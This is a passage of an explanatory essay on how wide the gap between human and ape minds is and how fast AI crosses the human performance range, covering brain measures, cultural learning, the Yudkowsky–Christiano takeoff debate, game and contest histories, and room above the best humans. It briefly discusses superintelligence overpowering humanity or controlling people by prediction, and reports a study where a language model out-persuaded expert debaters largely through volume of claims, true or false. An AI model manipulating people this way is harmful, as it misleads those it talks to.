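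These figures don't show how widely human ability varies. Given the correlation of 0.3 between brain size and IQ, someone with a brain of 1,700 cubic centimetres should on average score only about 23 IQ points above someone with a brain of 1,000. Extending the same line to the size of a chimpanzee's brain would predict an IQ of about 67. People with that score can talk and many of them hold jobs, so the relation among people doesn't carry over to chimpanzees. Either chimpanzee brains differ from ours in something besides size, or size has effects between species that it doesn't have within one.

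Whales and elephants are the standard objection to measuring minds by brain size. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as ours, and a sperm whale's nearly six times. Large bodies tend to have large brains, so the psychologist Harry Jerison proposed dividing an animal's brain weight by the weight one would expect in a mammal of its size. With weights in grams, this encephalization quotient is

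brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^(2/3)).

The encephalization quotient is 7.0 for a person of 65 kilograms with a brain of 1,350 grams. A chimpanzee of 45 kilograms with a brain of 380 grams gets 2.5, an elephant about 1.3 and a sperm whale about 0.6. This restores the order most people expect, but the quotient has faults of its own. If the person gained 30 kilograms of fat, their quotient would fall to 5.4 with no change in their intelligence. Some small capuchin monkeys also score higher than every great ape except humans. Deaner and colleagues found in 2007 that among nonhuman primates, plain brain size predicts success at cognitive tasks better than the quotient does.

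Counting neurons might be better, because a large brain can be sparsely packed. Pika and colleagues put the human total at 86 billion, and they report that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, which may help explain how well their ravens performed. But elephants exceed humans on this measure too. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain. Nearly all of these were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and estimates for the chimpanzee are around 6 or 7 billion, so humans have somewhat more than twice as many.

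But a 2014 study by Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Unless pilot whales are much more intelligent than people, the number of cortical neurons doesn't rank minds by capability either.

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. Both lineages have kept evolving since then, for a total of about 12 million years of separate evolution. Monkeys split from apes between 24 and 29 million years ago, and birds from mammals about 300 million years ago. Ravens nevertheless did about as well as apes on most of the test battery. The time since two species split limits how different they can become, but even very different species can evolve similar abilities.

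Human brains are about two to four times a chimpanzee's by most of these measures. We can't tell from biology how much a difference of that size should improve performance.

### Better brains or more to learn from

People do far more than four times as much with their brains as chimpanzees do. One explanation is that human brains passed some threshold, so that a moderate improvement in the individual brought an enormous gain. Yudkowsky makes this kind of argument about chimpanzees and linear algebra.

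The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks we give individual brains too much credit. His book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills, stranded in the Australian interior in 1861, ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Local people made the plant safe to eat through several steps whose purpose is not obvious. The explorers apparently skipped some steps and grew weaker however much they ate. They had modern human brains but lacked the knowledge local people had accumulated over many generations.

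Michael Tomasello, a psychologist and a co-author of the 2007 test battery, compares this accumulation to a ratchet. People copy each other closely enough that an improvement seldom slips back, and the next person can start from it. A small calculation shows how powerful this can be. Suppose each generation invents one useful technique and passes on a share f of all the techniques it knows. The stock of techniques, K, stops growing when

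K = f × K + 1, which gives K = 1 / (1 − f).

If a group keeps half of its techniques each generation, its stock levels off at 2, while the stock of an equally inventive group that keeps 99% levels off at 100.

Chimpanzees have some of what this requires. In a 2024 study, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with 66 chimpanzees in Zambia for three months, and none solved it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the solution. In 2025 van Leeuwen's team described chimpanzees at the same sanctuary who had picked up from one another the habit of dangling grass from their ears, which brings no reward. Both results count against the idea that only humans can learn from others what they wouldn't have invented themselves, but neither shows chimpanzees building on what they learn over many generations.

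If culture explains most of the gap between humans and great apes, the size of the gap depends on whom we compare. Herrmann and colleagues think that a child growing up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, so such a person might not be far above a chimpanzee. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but their technology was much closer to a chimpanzee's. Since then, the performance distance between the species has grown enormously while the design distance has hardly changed. The distance between the village idiot and Einstein has probably grown too, because a Stone Age Einstein had no physics to excel at.

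Yet culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes who grow up among people don't become like them. Kanzi had years of human company and language training, and he got further than other bonobos but remained well short of an ordinary child. Something in a child's brain makes the difference, even if it mainly lets the child learn from others. Henrich and Tomasello don't deny this, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about what the difference in brains is for, and so about how much better than an ape a solitary person would be at solving an unfamiliar problem.

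The cause of the gap between humans and great apes affects what it can tell us about superintelligences. If the gap arose because each human reasons better, further improvement of the same kind might produce another gap like it. But if it arose because humans are good at copying each other, an individual who was even better at copying would soon run out of people who knew more than they did.

### From chimpanzees to machines

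In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that a small change to an ape's brain led to gains as large as the moon landings, but he disputes the common argument that a modest change to a machine might therefore have an equally dramatic effect. He points out that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. For most of our ancestors' history, an ape left more descendants by finding food, avoiding predators and managing its rivals. Skill at inventing things or passing on knowledge barely counted, so apes stayed bad at both, even though some simple changes would have helped a great deal.

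Once our ancestors had enough culture for these skills to be useful, selection began to favour them and they improved quickly. On this account, the jump came from a change in what evolution was selecting for. AI developers, by contrast, select for useful abilities from the start and would already have made the easy improvements, so Christiano expects no comparable jump.

On this argument, chimpanzees can be close to us in design but very far from us in technology, because nothing had pushed their design towards technology. It also implies that the small design distance is a poor guide to how much development effort machines will need. The argument's weak point is the assumption that developers will push in all the right directions. They can only select for what they measure, so if an important ability didn't show up in their tests until it was fairly advanced, they could neglect it as evolution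 did. Yudkowsky would also object to the history, since he thinks our ancestors had been competing on cleverness for a long time.

Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* attacks the comparison more directly, calling it deceptive to say that a superintelligence will be to us as we are to chimpanzees. His main reason is that our ancestors went from nothing to something in language and technology, and nobody can repeat that step. Chimpanzees have no science, so our lead over them in science isn't a distance we could measure out again above Einstein.

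This objection is a good reason not to use the chimpanzee as a unit of measurement, but it is less reassuring. A chess beginner knows the rules and can follow an explanation of a champion's moves, so in that sense both have taken the step from nothing to something, but the beginner still loses every game to the champion.

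## How long machines took to pass through the human range

When people and machines attempt the same task, we can look up the year the best machine reached the level of a beginner or an untrained adult, and the year it passed the best human. The time between the two roughly measures development effort. It doesn't measure the distance in performance, because developers can cover the same distance quickly or slowly.

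The time chess programs took to cross the human range depended on both the width of the range and how fast the programs improved. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that a program rated about 800 existed by 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the 2,851 of the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov. Programs had gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year. If programs had improved twice as fast, the crossing would have taken about 25 years, though the gap between Kasparov and a beginner would have been the same. Programs gained another 656 points by 2020, or 47 a year, so they don't seem to have improved unusually slowly within the human range.

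### Six histories

AI Impacts (2020) has collected histories like this for several tasks. Its definitions of the bottom and the top vary a good deal.

| Task | Lower mark | Upper mark | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of about 800 (1957) | Rating above the best human's (2006) | About 49 |
| Go | Better than a beginner (before 1987) | Win over the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Wins over novices (about 1956) | Six draws with the world champion (1994) | About 38, at least 33 |
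| StarCraft | Able to beat someone who has just learned (1998) | Win over a strong professional (2018) | Given as 21, but the dates are 20 apart |
| ImageNet (naming what a photograph shows) | Median of five untrained people, 81% right (2012) | Better of two trained people, 94.9% right (2015) | 3 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease | Just below a specialist (1996) | Level with eight specialists (2016) | Given as about 10, but the dates are 20 apart |

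Chess is the only game in which the upper mark is clearly the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* ends the crossing with a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook never beat him. The StarCraft history ends with a win over the player MaNa, who according to Korzekwa (2020) seems to have come 13th in that year's championship series. That result also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

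In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) accepts that AlphaGo's win in a short match against Ke Jie in May 2017 didn't prove it was the better player. But that October, a new version won 89 out of 100 games against the May version. Because gaps in Elo ratings add up, the October version should have been at least Ke Jie's equal if the May version could have won even 11% of its games against him. The argument is convincing because 11% is such a low requirement.

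ImageNet's three years is the shortest time in the table, and its upper mark is the least demanding. Few people practise labelling photographs, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) acknowledges that nobody knows how well a talented person could do with long training. The "best human" on ImageNet may be comparable to a chess player with a few weeks' practice.

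The retinopathy history starts near specialist level, so it doesn't cover the human range, and even that starting point is debatable. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* averages the results of 14 specialists, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. The 1996 program caught 88% and cleared 84%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had the disease, the specialists would miss 18 cases and raise 45 false alarms, while the program would miss about 12 and raise about 149. Google's 2016 program would miss two or three and raise about 59. By missed cases alone, the crossing could be dated to 1996, but even Google's program would raise more false alarms than the average specialist, so by that measure it hadn't happened by 2016.

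### Where to put the floor

The answer can change by decades depending on the rating chosen as the lower mark. An average chess player has a rating of about 1,500, and a program had passed that by 1984. Measured from that level, the crossing took somewhat over 22 years, rather than the 49 years measured from a rating of 800 in 1957. The 800 figure is uncertain. It comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to have given a source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950.

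The early draughts record is no better. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and the head of IBM correctly predicted that a demonstration to shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that the program played at least as well as a beginner. Even that seems generous, because shareholders need not be good judges of draughts. By 1962 the program had beaten a player who later became champion of Connecticut. For StarCraft, Korzekwa relies on private conversations with people who write programs that play the game.

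The figure for poker also depends on where the human range is taken to start. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by a question from AI Impacts, finds that programs for the limited-betting form of Texas Hold 'Em took 18 years to go from "better than average" in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. But it also describes ORAC, a 1983 program that was probably better than a first-time player. If the range starts at a true beginner, the crossing took at least 32 years.

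The same project dates ImageNet differently. It treats a 5.1% error rate as average human performance, although AI Impacts' expert got that score, and counts half that rate as superhuman. By these definitions, machines went from beginner to superhuman between 2013 and 2017. Machines also took four years to cross the human range if we keep AI Impacts' upper mark but start with the worst of its five volunteers, who got 74% right, because the winning program of 2011 did equally well.

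AI Impacts also recorded how long machines took to reach the bottom of the human range. They took almost no time in chess and StarCraft, and less than ten years in draughts. On ImageNet, machines needed over 14 years to match an untrained person, then three more to pass a trained one. Scott Alexander's rejected theory, that people differ little at the things brains evolved to do, fits these results quite well. Everyone starts with an excellent visual system, so a machine that can see as well as an untrained person needs little further improvement to match a trained one. A chess beginner knows little beyond the rules, which any chess program also has.

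### Faster computers

Some of the progress in chess came from faster computers rather than better programming. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists leading programs together with the machines that ran them. In 1984 the best program had a rating of 1,631 on a 4-megahertz processor. The program that passed human level in 2005, a year before AI Impacts' date, ran at 1,200 megahertz, which is 300 times as fast, or a little over eight doublings. If each doubling was worth 60 rating points, faster clocks supplied about 490 of the roughly 1,200 points that programs gained in those 21 years. Hardware's true share may be higher, because later chips also did more in each clock cycle.

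For a more recent period, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30% to 50% of the improvement in chess programs to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Faster hardware contributed 189 points out of a total gain of 379 or 631, depending on how one measures it. All the programs it compared were already far better than people, so the shares may have been different before programs reached that level.

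Developers therefore spent part of those 49 years waiting for better chips. Developers who already had plenty of computing power when they reached beginner level might get from there to the champion's level much faster. Developers can also buy more computers instead of waiting for better ones, as AI companies now do. Crossing the human range in three years may then take more work, money and computation than a crossing that took thirty.

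### Why so many games

Four of the five histories of machines crossing the human range listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* are about games. Games are convenient to study because they have clear results and long records. They also attract people who practise for decades, which pushes the top of the human range higher than in most jobs. Ordinary work is harder to include because researchers often compare programs only with experts, so nobody knows when the programs passed beginners.

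Choosing tasks that machines have mastered also biases the list toward short crossings, because it leaves out any that are unfinished, such as one that started in 1960 and is still going on. Very fast crossings may be missing too, because nobody thinks to write the history of a machine that passed everyone almost at once, as the first electronic calculators did at long division. These two biases work in opposite directions, and six cases are too few to show which is larger.

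### Language models in human contests

Some contests now let us rank language models among large numbers of people on tasks other than board games. The models have crossed much of the human range in these contests within one to three years.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in the tradition of Chollet's work on learning efficiency. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2025, the average human test-taker scored 60% and the best language models scored a few per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% in December 2025. Machines passed the human average in February 2026, eleven months after the test's release, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69% and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think about 85%. The foundation confirmed both results. The top of the human range is less clear, because at least two people solved each puzzle but one person might not be able to solve them all.

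The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets its medal thresholds after each year's papers. In July 2024 a system from Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into a formal language for it, and it spent up to three days on some of them. A year later language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, exactly the gold threshold, in the 4.5 hours a day that contestants get. Olympiad officials marked Google's answers, but OpenAI's score is a company claim because OpenAI hired the former medallists who marked its answers.

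The machines reached the gold threshold in July 2025 but not the top of the human range, since five students got full marks. The medal thresholds are also a poor guide to the lower half of that range. The best publicly available model got 13 points on the same papers, too few for bronze, but most adults would get close to zero.

Competitive programmers on the website Codeforces have ratings that work much like Elo ratings. OpenAI reported a rating of 392 for GPT-4 in March 2023, which put it in the bottom 5%. In December 2024 the company claimed a rating of about 2,700 for its o3 model, higher than roughly 99.8% of competitors. The best human rating at that time was just over 4,000. By the rating formula, o3 should have beaten that person less than once in a thousand contests.

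At the world finals for university programming teams in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems, according to the company, while the best human team solved eleven. If that counts as passing the best humans, machines took two and a half years to cross the human range. But the start and end points come from different contests, and the starting point isn't really the bottom of that range, since people who can't program don't enter.

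In forecasting, models have improved more slowly near the top of the human range. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models for the probabilities of future events and scores them by average squared error. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In 2024 the best model scored 0.122, almost the same as the median member of the public (0.121), while superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.096. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The questions and scoring had changed, so these numbers don't directly measure the models' improvement, but a gap remained. Extrapolating the trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

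These crossings look short compared with the one in chess, but companies spent far more on them each year than anyone spent on chess programs. The contestants are mostly volunteers who like the subject, so the real human range extends below their scores.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 someone wrote on X that the biggest lesson of recent years was that Yudkowsky's chart, which showed a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he said the gap had taken up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

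Seven per cent of 75 years is 5.25 years, and 5.25 years before the middle of 2025 was the spring of 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so on his other suggestion the crossing had lasted little more than a year. The crossing had not finished in either case, because nobody claimed that a machine had reached Einstein's level.

The percentage is a share of seventy-five calendar years, which makes the crossing look smaller than it was, because people put far more work and computation into AI in the 2020s than in the 1950s. If the effort per year had doubled every five years since 1950, the last five years would account for about half of the total. If it had doubled every two years, they would account for more than 80%.

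Yudkowsky also said that he had won one of the few clear bets on the matter. In an earlier exchange, he had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 above 16%, and Paul Christiano had put it below 8%. The result should shift the odds towards Yudkowsky's expectations over Christiano's by a factor of at least two, although both had thought it unlikely.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the concession. He had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about how AI would go, and he complained that they had never publicly acknowledged this. Another participant asked what evidence he had in mind. This person understood the 2008 essay to be about how much room there is above human intelligence, and thought nothing in recent AI bore on that.

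Shlegeris then partly withdrew, agreeing with the essay on that point and saying he had been sloppy to treat the chart as a claim about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next. Yudkowsky replied that Shlegeris needn't take anything back. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and that he hadn't meant the space above Einstein. His concession is about development effort, so it doesn't change the 2008 claim about brain design or shorten the line to the right of Einstein.

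How bad the mistake was depends on what one had expected. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had written that a "fast" rise meant one taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. A former employee of the institute he co-founded remembered colleagues expecting AI to go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Five years is far longer. Others replied that even ten more years would look nearly vertical on a graph of the history of intelligence. That is true, but the difference matters to anyone deciding what to do, because a government can pass a law in five years but not in a week.

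### Whether machines have reached the human range at all

Yudkowsky's figure assumes that we know when a machine first counted as human-level. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that machines were already well inside the human range. They started from the common idea that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike design or superintelligence, since no individual person has all of these.

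Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the lowest as basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle level requires olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the best language models meet the lower two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

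Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that test scores show much less than this. Companies train models on material close to the tests, and medical models can give correct answers when important inputs are missing, yet their answers become unstable when a case changes slightly. In another experiment, language models often gave news sites the same reliability ratings as human judges did. When the evidence was thin, the people became more cautious or withheld judgment, but the models stayed confident. The three writers add that, as of early 2026, models had trouble with long tasks and relied on people to set up and check their work.

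These are good reasons to doubt that a contest score carries over to a job. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that is a forecast, and it depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. They also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the established one but object to judging intelligence by behavior, even though Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on behavior.

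The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a purer version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A big enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that we are entitled to use what we know about how a machine works when we judge it. But the table, though impossible to build, could achieve as much as whatever it matched. His objection is about whether to use the word "intelligence", so it doesn't affect performance distance.

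Another philosopher, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues treat general intelligence. They define it by what people can do, but when critics mention controlling a body, they call the requirement a bias towards humans. They argue that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost no intelligence when he could hardly move. This is true of Hawking, but leaving out physical skills also raises a language model's score, as any change in the weighting of skills might. Will Conner, also commenting at Daily Nous, thought Chen and colleagues had dismissed too quickly the idea that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. They had answered that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only spoke when asked a question.

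*Turing cycles* (2026), a critique from the same month, objects that the Nature comment treats "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same. It argues that the larger mistake was to ask the question at all.

The two sides mostly agree on what the models scored but disagree on what a machine must do to enter the human range. If olympiad medals count heavily, machines entered it some years ago and are now near the top. But if a machine must hold an ordinary job without supervision, it may not yet have passed the least capable worker, in which case its passage through the range hasn't begun and can't be timed.

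### Why the crossing took years

Anyone who expected machines to shoot past us has several explanations to choose from, and they lead to different expectations about what happens next.

One explanation is that the delay comes from the way language models learn, which begins with predicting text that people wrote. Ordinary writing is plentiful and much easier to collect than the reasoning of geniuses, so a model quickly reaches an ordinary human level, after which each further gain is harder. Yudkowsky seems to favour something like this. If it is right, progress should have slowed once models had absorbed most of the available text, except in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and the model can learn by trial and error. A machine that learned in some other way might cross the whole human range in one training run.

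The contest results fit the prediction about mathematics and programming, but the predicted slowdown is harder to find. The length of the software tasks that models can complete grew at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it. Defenders of the prediction answer that the relevant comparison is within a single training run, where a model goes from random output to something like human ability in months, while each later improvement needs new ideas from human researchers. Both descriptions may be accurate, since they cover different periods. But this explanation can't account for chess, where programs took half a century to pass through the human range and didn't learn from human text.

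Another explanation is that models make up for mediocre ability with an enormous amount of knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve standard problems. A person who had read every textbook could pass many exams without being especially bright. If performance rises only slowly with knowledge, models will move slowly through the human range. If this explanation is right, models should do worst where nothing they have read helps much, and they should need many more examples than people do to learn something new. A modest gain in real ability, added to that knowledge, could then have a very large effect.

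Machines do need more examples than people, as AlphaGo did at Go. However, game programs use networks perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, which are perhaps ten to a hundred times smaller than a brain, and larger networks learn more from each example. Developers have also had little reason to reduce the number of examples, because a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. The ARC-AGI-2 results are evidence against a strong form of this explanation, since the puzzles are meant to be new to everyone, though companies can train models on similar ones.

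Scott Alexander suggested that uneven skills, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep, could also hold a machine's average within the human range for a long time. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and machines master them one after another, taking two years to go from the worst human to the best at each. The machine's average would then stay within the human range for about twenty years, unless its lead in the early skills was big enough to make up for the rest. If this is right, crossings should be short on narrow tests and long for whole jobs, which are delayed by the last few skills. This fits language models well, since they can win programming contests but can't do some programmers' jobs. It explains chess less well, because chess is already about as narrow as a task can be.

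The remaining possibility is that the human range is wide, as AI Impacts says it is for performance, and that wide ranges take a long time to cross. In that case, single skills should take years too, whatever method developers use. Chess, Go and draughts all fit this explanation, even though their programs used different methods. ImageNet doesn't fit, unless machines crossed its range quickly because the upper mark for human performance was set too low. The recent contests fit only if we measure the crossing in effort instead of years.

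Some defenders of the chart say that none of this tests it, because language models aren't the kind of general mind it was about. They still expect such a mind to pass from the village idiot to Einstein very quickly. They may be right, but their defence means that no evidence can count against the chart until someone builds such a mind. One defender has made a claim that people could check sooner. He thinks the computers that trained the best models of 2025 would be enough to train a superintelligence, if somebody knew how. He will have been wrong if developers find that each step towards Einstein takes many times more computing power than the last, even with better methods.

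## How much room there is above the best humans

How far Yudkowsky's line should extend above Einstein depends on how much better than the best humans a machine could be, and that varies by task. Noughts and crosses leaves almost no room for improvement, because a careful ten-year-old can draw even against AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer could run.

### Easy tasks and impossible ones

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that a task can leave little room above the best humans for two reasons. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Their examples of very hard tasks come from chaotic systems, in which small errors in what we know grow exponentially.

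Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e and doubles every T days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches L. The forecast then lasts for

T × log₂(L / e) days.

If the temperature error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2 degrees, a forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees has five doublings, or ten days. Halving the initial error adds two days. Making it a million times smaller adds about 40, so even with instruments that precise, a forecaster couldn't predict the weather three months ahead. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the missing information is about the present state of the air. Quantum uncertainty also limits how small the initial error can be.

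The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If the first halving of the error extended the forecast by two days, the next by one day, the next by half a day and so on, the total gain would never exceed four days.

Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations do worse than historical averages at forecasting more than about ten days ahead. That figure is rough, and forecasts keep getting better. But short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate while the computing power behind them has grown exponentially, roughly as the formula would lead us to expect.

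Chaos often leaves averages predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson also point out that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how unpredictable this makes a whole person. If the effect is large, a superintelligence would find it harder to control someone over a long period by predicting their response to everything it said.

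Some readers of the essay objected that minds mostly use intelligence to act. People who can't forecast the weather carry umbrellas, and a good pinball player keeps the ball away from parts of the table where its path becomes unpredictable. Someone balancing a broom on one hand needs to predict its fall only a fraction of a second ahead, because they keep correcting it. This works only while they can watch the broom and nobody is pushing it the other way. Another reader imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion clever and conscientious people, all thinking at 100 times human speed. It would be far ahead of us but still bad at long-range weather forecasts.

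That seems right, so a low ceiling on forecasting is weak evidence of a low ceiling on what a mind can achieve. Small improvements can also be valuable. A gambler with a 51% chance of winning each £1 bet at even odds can expect to be about £200 up after 10,000 bets, and has about a 98% chance of being ahead.

### Chess above the champion

Chess had a lot of room above the best humans. The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. Programs had passed the best humans some years earlier and have kept improving. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives ratings from volunteers who play programs against each other. The program Stockfish 18 is rated 4,093 on their list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3,829 on a list that uses a different set of shuffled positions.

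Chess ratings can be used to predict results only between players in the same pool, as the chess website Lichess warns its users. Each list has its own arbitrary zero, so subtracting Carlsen's record rating from Stockfish's doesn't give a real lead. The difference is 1,211 points using the first list and 947 using the second. If those leads were real, Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in 1,000 games by the first list and four by the second.

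De Billoëz (2026) asks in the forum discussion *Real engine ELO* how Stockfish 17.1 can be rated almost 3,800 in fast games and 3,600 in slower ones. John Kominek, who tests chess programs as a hobby, answered that the two ratings come from unconnected pools. He had once given several versions of Stockfish more and more computation per move, and above a certain level each version played only against itself. Two older versions climbed past 4,000 points while newer ones levelled off around 3,600, although Kominek is sure the newer ones would easily beat the older ones in a match. A Swedish group that rated chess computers tried to keep its list in line with human ratings. It lowered all its ratings by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000, when the top programs looked too strong compared with people.

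Handicap games are better evidence, because people and programs play each other. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event at which 19 strong players faced the program Leela, which started each game with one or two pieces missing. The people played at the slow pace of serious tournaments and could win prize money. Leela played quickly on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. In 31 games without one of its rooks, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166, so it did as well as a player rated 2,321 would with all the pieces.

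From these games and faster ones, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 when it starts without a rook, and about 2,600 when it starts without a knight. The knight estimate is uncertain because the event included only two such games, and Leela won both. In very fast games the gap is wider. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at that speed, lost 14 to 2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it gave up a rook.

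A perfect player with an extra rook would always win, so Leela gets its results from human mistakes. In Jerusalem, no one beat it with less than 97% accuracy, as judged by Stockfish. This shows that how much room there is for better play in a game depends on the opponent. No one can do better than draw at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, but against small children a program that set traps would win more often than one that only avoided losing.

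There may be little room left above the best chess programs when they play each other. Kominek found that newer versions of Stockfish could always get a draw from some starting positions. A player that can draw half its games against any opponent will score at least 25%, so by Elo's formula even a perfect opponent can be at most about 191 points above it. The gap between Carlsen and the best programs could therefore be much larger than the gap between those programs and perfect play, at least in rating points.

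### Persuading strangers

Decades of chess programs have shown how much room there was above the human champion. Persuasion is a more recent case and has more practical importance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with either a person or a language model.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with someone trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated to politics.

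| Persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best tenth or so from a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who came back for coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual clearly outdid the AI, and the highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

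In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

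The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the total number of claims, true or false, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well.

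So in text conversations between strangers, there was room for at least four points of improvement over the best group of people. We don't know the upper limit, but someone who already agrees can't move far, and adding more claims must eventually stop helping. People who can speak face to face, or who already have their audience's trust, might also do better than the debaters.

### Faster, more numerous or better

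In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together greatly outperform anything we have now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. The AI in the persuasion experiments was ahead of people mostly in speed. When it was limited to a human pace, it was about as good as a very good debater.

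Speed alone could make an enormous difference. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. But it would still have to wait for physical processes. If a research project needs five years of thought and then five years of growing cells in dishes, the fast mind would finish in about five years instead of ten.

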